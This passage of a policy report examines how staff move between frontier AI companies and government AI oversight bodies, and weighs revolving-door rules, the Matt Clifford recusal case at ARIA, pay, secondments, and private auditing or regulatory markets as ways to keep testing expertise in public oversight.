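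Former company researchers can keep their industry friendships and opinions after selling their shares. They could also bring the industry's view of risk with them and neglect the same problems the companies do. Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers concentrated on model behaviour and testing before release, while only academic researchers gave much attention to ethics and bias. An institute staffed from company safety teams might therefore be very good at testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make anthrax, but less interested in whether it treats job applicants fairly.

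The evidence that recruits from AI companies have narrowed UK AISI's work is weak. The institute also studies the manipulation of people's opinions and how society can cope with widespread AI, and governments have their own reasons to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. Former company staff do not simply repeat their employers' views. Irving criticised the pressure to move quickly, and Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

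Critics are more worried about what people like Christiano will leave unsaid. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum's version of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, argued that the companies had captured the field of AI safety, and took Christiano's new role as a commitment not to discuss those companies honestly. So far he has been frank about the general danger. In three lectures that November, he argued that AI was at high risk of taking control from humans within three years and that developers should probably slow down. However, BetaKit noted that he did not discuss the decisions of particular companies or governments when he spoke to reporters in October. He advises a government and sits on OpenAI's controlling board, and either role could explain this.

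### Why nobody can calculate the balance

Known staff figures give a rough estimate of total net flow at two institutions. The EU AI Office gained about 15 people between September 2025 and mid-2026, and UK AISI's technical staff grew by at least ten after August 2025. Neither figure shows how many people came from AI companies or left for them.

At CAISI, the few known moves add up to a net gain or a net loss depending on which ones are counted. Christiano and Collin Burns had both worked at frontier companies before they joined, though the government removed Burns within days. Elizabeth Kelly left and later joined Anthropic. Counting all three gives a net gain of one person. Leaving out Burns gives zero, and also leaving out Christiano, because he came from a non-profit rather than directly from OpenAI, gives a net loss of one.

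A proper calculation would need the number of people who joined and left each institution every year, their previous and next employers, the kind of work they did and how long they stayed. It would also need to account for changes of role. Leung might appear on a staff list as one person both before and after September 2026, although she had moved from a full-time technical post to an advisory one.

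Even a complete record of moves would not show whether new hires could do the work of the people who left. Kelly negotiated access to companies' models and Christiano tested the models, so neither could easily have replaced the other. If UK AISI lost three biological-weapons testers and hired three software engineers from OpenAI, its headcount would stay the same. It would probably get better at testing AI agents, but it might have to stop its biological tests until it found qualified replacements.

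## Which measures keep expertise in oversight, and what do they cost?

A government that fears losing the staff who test AI models for biological-weapons risks can restrict the jobs they take next, make their current jobs more attractive, or pay outside organisations to run some of the tests. Most existing law in this area restricts the jobs people take next, mainly to prevent favours and lobbying rather than skill shortages.

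### Rules on jobs after public office

Britain's *Business Appointment Rules* apply to ministers and to Crown servants of every grade, including civil servants and special advisers. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to senior civil servants for two years after their last day of paid employment. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants guidance* sets a period of one year for some lower grades.

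UK AISI is part of a government department, so its testers are normally civil servants and must follow the rules on taking jobs after government. Those rules might delay a tester's move to an AI company or limit what she can discuss, but they probably wouldn't keep her at the institute. Booth-Smith and Sunak both joined Anthropic under conditions that mainly restricted lobbying, and a tester who wants to build evaluations for a company doesn't need to lobby.

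Unpaid advisers seem to fall outside the British rules for officials, because the two-year period starts on the last day of paid employment and they have no such day. A confidentiality agreement could still bind them.

Enforcement of the UK's Business Appointment Rules has been weak. Eric Pickles, a former chair of ACOBA, told MPs that the committee was "next to useless" (Markson 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The government abolished it in October 2025. The prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards now deals with former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission deals with former officials, according to the Institute for Government. ACOBA's last chair doubted that this reorganisation would be enough (Civil Service World, *Reforms alone not enough warns final Acoba chair*). In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, proposed that the Cabinet Office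 look into sanctions for people who break the rules (Allott 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*).

American law has a lifetime ban and a one-year ban, but neither stops anyone from taking a job with an AI company. The lifetime ban covers specific matters that an official personally handled, according to PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions*. The one-year ban stops senior officials from contacting their former agency to influence it on any subject, and from advising foreign entities. It applies above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021 (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, 2023). Bonuses and location supplements do not count, according to the July 2023 draft of their paper, *Closing the Revolving Door*, so even a well-paid tester can fall below the threshold.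 An unpaid adviser would also fall below it, although the lifetime ban could still apply if the government had formally appointed her.

Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden added their own ethics pledges in 2009, 2017 and 2021, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. Such pledges are easy to cancel. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo's *Leave the Door Open?* cites a report that Trump revoked his lobbying order hours before he left office in January 2021.

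The EU applies the broadest test to the jobs its staff take after leaving. Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires them to tell their institution about any job, paid or unpaid, that they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests. Senior officials also face a 12-month ban on lobbying former colleagues about matters they were responsible for. These rules also apply to temporary and contract staff, so they should cover the specialists in the EU AI Office's safety unit.

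| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period after leaving | One or two years, depending on grade | One year for senior staff; life for matters personally handled | Two years |
| Can the rules block a technical job? | They can delay it or attach conditions | No, they restrict contacts and representation | Yes, if it conflicts with the institution's interests |
| Testers | Covered | Lifetime ban applies; one-year ban depends on salary | Covered |
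| Unpaid outside advisers | Apparently not covered | Below the salary threshold | Not covered unless they are EU staff |

### A test of the American one-year ban

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the salary threshold to test whether officials care about the ban. If they did not, about as many would earn slightly less than the threshold as slightly more. The researchers obtained payroll data on the civilian federal workforce from 2004 to 2021, about 22 million records, with one per employee per year. They compared the actual spread of salaries near the threshold with the smooth spread they would expect if the ban had no effect.

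Officials in some agencies clustered just below the threshold. In the agencies where Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) reports a significant effect, 3.6 times as many people earned up to $5,000 below it as up to $5,000 above it. The ban did not apply to Securities and Exchange Commission staff until the end of 2013, and they started clustering below the threshold only in 2014, which suggests that they were responding to the ban.

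The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimates changed a lot between versions of the study.

| Version | Agencies with a significant effect | Share of their staff who responded | Pay they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 13 | 32% | 5% |
| July 2023 | 35 | 31% | 15%, or $11,000 |
| October 2023 | 33 | 49% | 7.4%, or $6,400 |

The October figures seem to be current, since Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, cites the same 49% and 7.4% from a version due to appear in the Journal of Finance. In all three versions, many officials accept lower pay to keep their career options open. But these officials tend to be fairly senior and near the threshold, so the 49% should not be applied to a testing institute's junior engineers.

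Earlier in their careers, the officials who stayed below the threshold had won more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but they accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold. So a salary-based ban can weaken an agency even when nobody leaves. An able tester might refuse to lead a team because the extra pay would trigger the ban.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to estimate what other rules would do. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency towards companies by 0.5% and the number of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and the number of willing recruits by 0.2%. These effects are tiny, partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. Doubling the chance of catching lenient officials would halve leniency but reduce the number of willing recruits by 4.1%.

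The recruitment estimates depend on an assumption about how sensitive people are to the value of a government career. In the July draft, a 1% fall in that value reduces the supply of recruits by about 0.25%. AI engineers with several job offers could be far more sensitive. If a 1% fall in value reduced their supply by 1%, the draft's 3% loss of recruits from stricter monitoring would rise to more than 11%. The model also counts recruits but doesn't account for differences in their quality.

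### Would tougher rules put people off?

Evidence from politics suggests that restrictions can reduce departures and recruitment. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, compared US state legislatures before and after states restricted former legislators from representing private interests before government. According to the abstract, fewer new candidates stood for office in states with these laws, sitting legislators were less likely to leave, and more elections were uncontested.

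A ban may not deter the people an institution most wants. Gamalerio and Trombetta (2025), in *Jumping without Parachutes*, argue that cooling-off periods mostly deter politicians with less education and skill, because they depend more on jobs they get through political connections. An AI tester's best job offers come from her technical skill, so a ban on lobbying would barely affect them. But a ban on working for AI companies could deter the strongest applicants first.

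If a strict ban made testers stay five years instead of four, an institute of 100 would need 20 recruits a year instead of 25 to keep its size. It would therefore grow if the ban deterred less than a fifth of recruits and shrink if it deterred more. Nobody has measured how such a ban affects retention or recruitment among AI testers.

A government could also pay departing staff to wait before joining a company, as some private employers do. If six testers a year left UK AISI for AI companies, paying each of them the institute's top salary of about $195,000 for a year would cost about $1.17 million. This would protect confidential information while it was still current, but the institute would be paying six people who no longer did any testing.

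Employers can also get around a ban that depends on pay. A 2007 US law barred congressional staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary from contacting their former employers for a year if they became lobbyists. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that salaries then clustered below that level. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite earlier research finding that post-employment rules reduced moves from Congress to lobbying but had little effect on state utility commissioners.

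Restrictions on contact also don't reduce the financial reward for joining a company. Charles-Cadogan models the prospect of a company job as a share option, worth αV − K if that is positive and nothing otherwise. V is the company's value, α is the fraction of it the official expects to receive, and K is her public salary. An official who expects $450,000 in shares and gives up a $195,000 salary gains $255,000. If the company's value doubles, her gain rises to $705,000. Real pay packages are more complicated, and the paper illustrates the model but doesn't test it on actual officials.

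### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

Matt Clifford's case tested whether someone could work for an AI company and keep a public post. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, spends public money on high-risk research, much of it related to AI. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), Clifford had chaired it for a full term when he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America. He had also advised the prime minister on AI.

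According to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), to the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July 2026. They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, agreed that Clifford could stay. He would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop information from ARIA giving the company an advantage.

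The job became public on 2 September. Two days later, Onwurah called it a "global lobbying role" in a letter for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and said keeping both posts created a clear conflict of interest. She asked about commercial secrets and the limits of recusal, as well as what assessment the government had made and how it had protected confidence in ARIA's independence.

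Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent the government six more questions (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). He asked when Clifford had told ministers about the job, what the August arrangement said, how officials had judged it sufficient, and whether they had considered how it would look to the public. He also asked whether the government would publish the assessment and review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies. Onwurah said questions remained despite the resignation, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

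McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. He had agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November, two months rather than the six first reported, while the department arranged to appoint a successor. The terms for this period were stricter than those of August:

- Clifford must withdraw from decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly.
- ARIA cannot agree any partnership with Anthropic.
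- He must not use his post to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- He must raise any concern that Anthropic's public positions conflict with his duties at ARIA.
- ARIA must report to the department every two weeks on how it has used the safeguards.

McDonald described the August assessment but did not promise to publish it. He also did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, though he asked officials to consider how the department could manage conflicts better.

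Under the stricter terms, recusal can keep a chair out of many decisions when one company has interests across a whole field. An ARIA grant for cheaper AI chips, for example, could help Anthropic without mentioning it. If a third of the board's decisions raised similar questions, the chair could do only two-thirds of the job. Requiring board members to resign before joining a frontier AI company would be simpler, but it might discourage people with business careers from joining public boards, which often rely on them.

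The dispute was about access and conflicts of interest, not a shortage of testers. ARIA funds research and does not oversee frontier models, so even fully resolving Clifford's conflict would not have helped UK AISI run more tests.

### Higher pay and faster hiring

Raising testers' pay directly addresses the gap between public and company salaries, but closing it would be very expensive. Paying 100 technical staff at UK AISI an extra $50,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about 6% of its budget. Matching the reported $550,000 for a mid-level Anthropic engineer would cost at least $35.5 million, or 40% of the budget. The smaller raise would still leave a large gap, so it would mainly help keep people who already want to do public work.

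A special pay scale could instead cover only the people who are hardest to replace. Paying ten biological-weapons testers an extra $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year. Colleagues on ordinary pay might resent this, and other departments could lose specialists to the better-paid posts. It is unclear how much UK AISI's higher salaries have helped it grow.

Faster hiring saved six person-years of work in the earlier example, in which an institute with 18 leavers a year filled each post four months sooner. The institute would have to pay salaries for those months and perhaps employ another recruiter. It could keep a list of candidates it had already interviewed. The main risk is that a rushed institute skips useful checks. It also cannot do much to speed up security clearances that another agency handles.

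Fixed-term posts can attract people who would not accept a permanent government career. They also make departures predictable, so managers can recruit a replacement before each person leaves. With 100 testers on three-year terms, a two-month overlap for each handover would cost about 5.5 person-years of salary a year. Offering extensions to the best people would reduce that cost.

Training posts can enlarge the pool of experts instead of moving them between employers, but they take up the time of the people an institute can least spare. If each trainee takes a fifth of a senior tester's time, ten trainees occupy two senior testers. Some trainees will join companies once they are trained, as Bond and Glode's model predicts. Requiring them to repay their training costs if they leave early would keep some longer, but would put off applicants who don't want to commit to staying.

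### Secondments and borrowed staff

A secondment can bring an expert into government at little public cost, particularly if the home employer keeps paying the expert's salary. Stanford lent Rob Reich to CAISI's predecessor on those terms. The government still loses seconded experts when their postings end, and they may feel loyal to the employer that pays them and will decide their next promotion.

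This worry has arisen in the UK technology department, which develops AI policy. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consulting firm, placed senior staff there. So did the Ellison Institute of Technology, founded by the Oracle billionaire Larry Ellison. Faculty, a British technology company with links to the Tony Blair Institute, placed one employee there.

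The Tony Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent that person back to do the same job. The secondment kept the expertise in government, but the official now had an outside employer with an interest in the policy. openDemocracy describes this as a possible loophole in rules meant to stop former civil servants from lobbying their old colleagues.

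The number of seconded experts is therefore a poor measure of independent capacity. A university researcher who returns to teaching has less of a conflict of interest than an AI company employee who would be assessing her own employer's rivals. A department could publish each secondee's home employer and who pays their salary, and keep secondees away from decisions that affect that employer. If the employer works across the whole AI sector, keeping them away presents the same difficulty as Clifford's recusal.

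### Auditors and evaluators outside government

Private audits would let governments use experts who will not work for public-sector pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours this approach. State legislators have taken up outside auditing in Illinois's SB 315, which concerns frontier developers, and California's AB 1405, which proposes a register of AI auditors. Requiring audits creates steady demand, which could persuade investors and universities to train more auditors. A register makes it easier to see who is available, but does not train more auditors.

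The number of qualified people cannot grow as fast as the number of posts. Suppose 80 experts are available for 100 oversight posts. If a new law creates another 20 auditing posts, vacancies will rise from 20 to 40 until employers train more people or recruit them from elsewhere. Private auditors can offer higher salaries than public bodies, so many of the new vacancies might be at UK AISI or CAISI.

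Audits would probably require many specialists relative to the size of the public institutes. If five developers each needed two audits a year, and each audit took six specialists three months, the audits would require 15 person-years of work annually. Drawing all these specialists from UK AISI would occupy 15% of its technical staff. Drawing them from the companies' own safety teams would add 15 person-years to outside scrutiny, but might weaken the companies' internal checks.

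Fifteen person-years of auditing would cost $6 million, at $400,000 per specialist per year for pay and overheads. That is a small sum for a frontier AI company but 60% of CAISI's regular annual funding. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has reason to please its client. A government could avoid this by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself.

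Evaluators placed inside a company could examine experiments while they are running and question the staff responsible, instead of waiting for a finished model. This should allow the same number of experts to learn more. But each evaluator would work for months beside people who could offer her a job. The contract could bar the company from hiring her for a year, though this might discourage applicants, as a government cooling-off period can. She would also need the right to report serious problems to a regulator, because the company could otherwise restrict what she told outsiders.

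Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private organisations a larger role through what they call regulatory markets. Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods.

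Regulatory markets could raise far more money for oversight than CAISI gets from Congress, because the companies would pay. Private regulators could also match company salaries and invest in new testing tools. But companies would have reason to choose the least demanding regulator. The government would have to notice when a regulator was failing and be willing to withdraw its licence, even if that left several companies without a regulator at once. The government would need fewer experts than if it tested every model itself, but they would have to be good enough to judge other specialists' methods.

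### Publishing where people go

A cheaper first step would be for each oversight body to publish where its departing staff go and what work they did. Eckstein and colleagues argue that agencies need to collect such information before they can design suitable rules. They studied 6,430 directors and executives at large US companies and found that moves from government differed by agency, seniority and industry. A single rule for every official could therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

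Britain already has part of the system it would need, because officials who need approval for a new job have to tell their department where they are going. The Civil Service Commission (2025) began publishing its advice on the most senior officials in October 2025. It also planned to audit how departments handle applications from officials below director general, the grades where most of UK AISI's testers probably work. The first audit began in April 2026, according to *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026). The commission could ask departments to report officials' destinations and how long posts stay vacant, as well as whether they had followed the rules.

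An institute that loses 20 staff a year could record this with a few days' work. The figures would help it decide whether to spend $5 million on higher pay or hire another recruiter, though they would not stop anyone leaving.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence that it works | Main cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish leavers' destinations | Shows which losses are worth preventing | Not a remedy in itself | A few days' work a year; small teams must protect privacy |
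| Ban on contacting former colleagues | Reduces the value of access and connections | Good evidence that US officials respond; little that it keeps them in post | Able staff may refuse promotion |
| Ban on joining AI companies | Could delay departures | Indirect, from state legislators | Could deter the strongest technical applicants |
| Recusal | Keeps an expert while limiting a conflict | Failed to satisfy MPs in Clifford's case | The expert cannot do part of the job |
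| Higher pay | Makes public posts more attractive | UK AISI has grown with higher pay, but other causes may explain it | $5 million a year for an extra $50,000 each for 100 staff |
| Faster hiring | Shortens vacancies and loses fewer candidates | Moderate, mainly from the EU AI Office's delays | Recruitment staff; risk of weaker checks |
| Fixed-term and training posts | Bring in people who do not want, or are not ready for, a permanent post | Strong interest in AI safety training; weak evidence on retention | Frequent handovers; senior staff's time |
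| Secondments | Add expertise for a limited period | Individual examples | Divided loyalties; expertise leaves when the posting ends |
| Private auditors and embedded evaluators | Bring company money and outside staff into oversight | Little direct evidence for frontier AI | May take testers from public bodies; auditors may depend on clients |
| Regulatory markets | Move much of the technical work to licensed private regulators | Largely untested for frontier AI | Companies may seek lenient regulators; government still needs experts |
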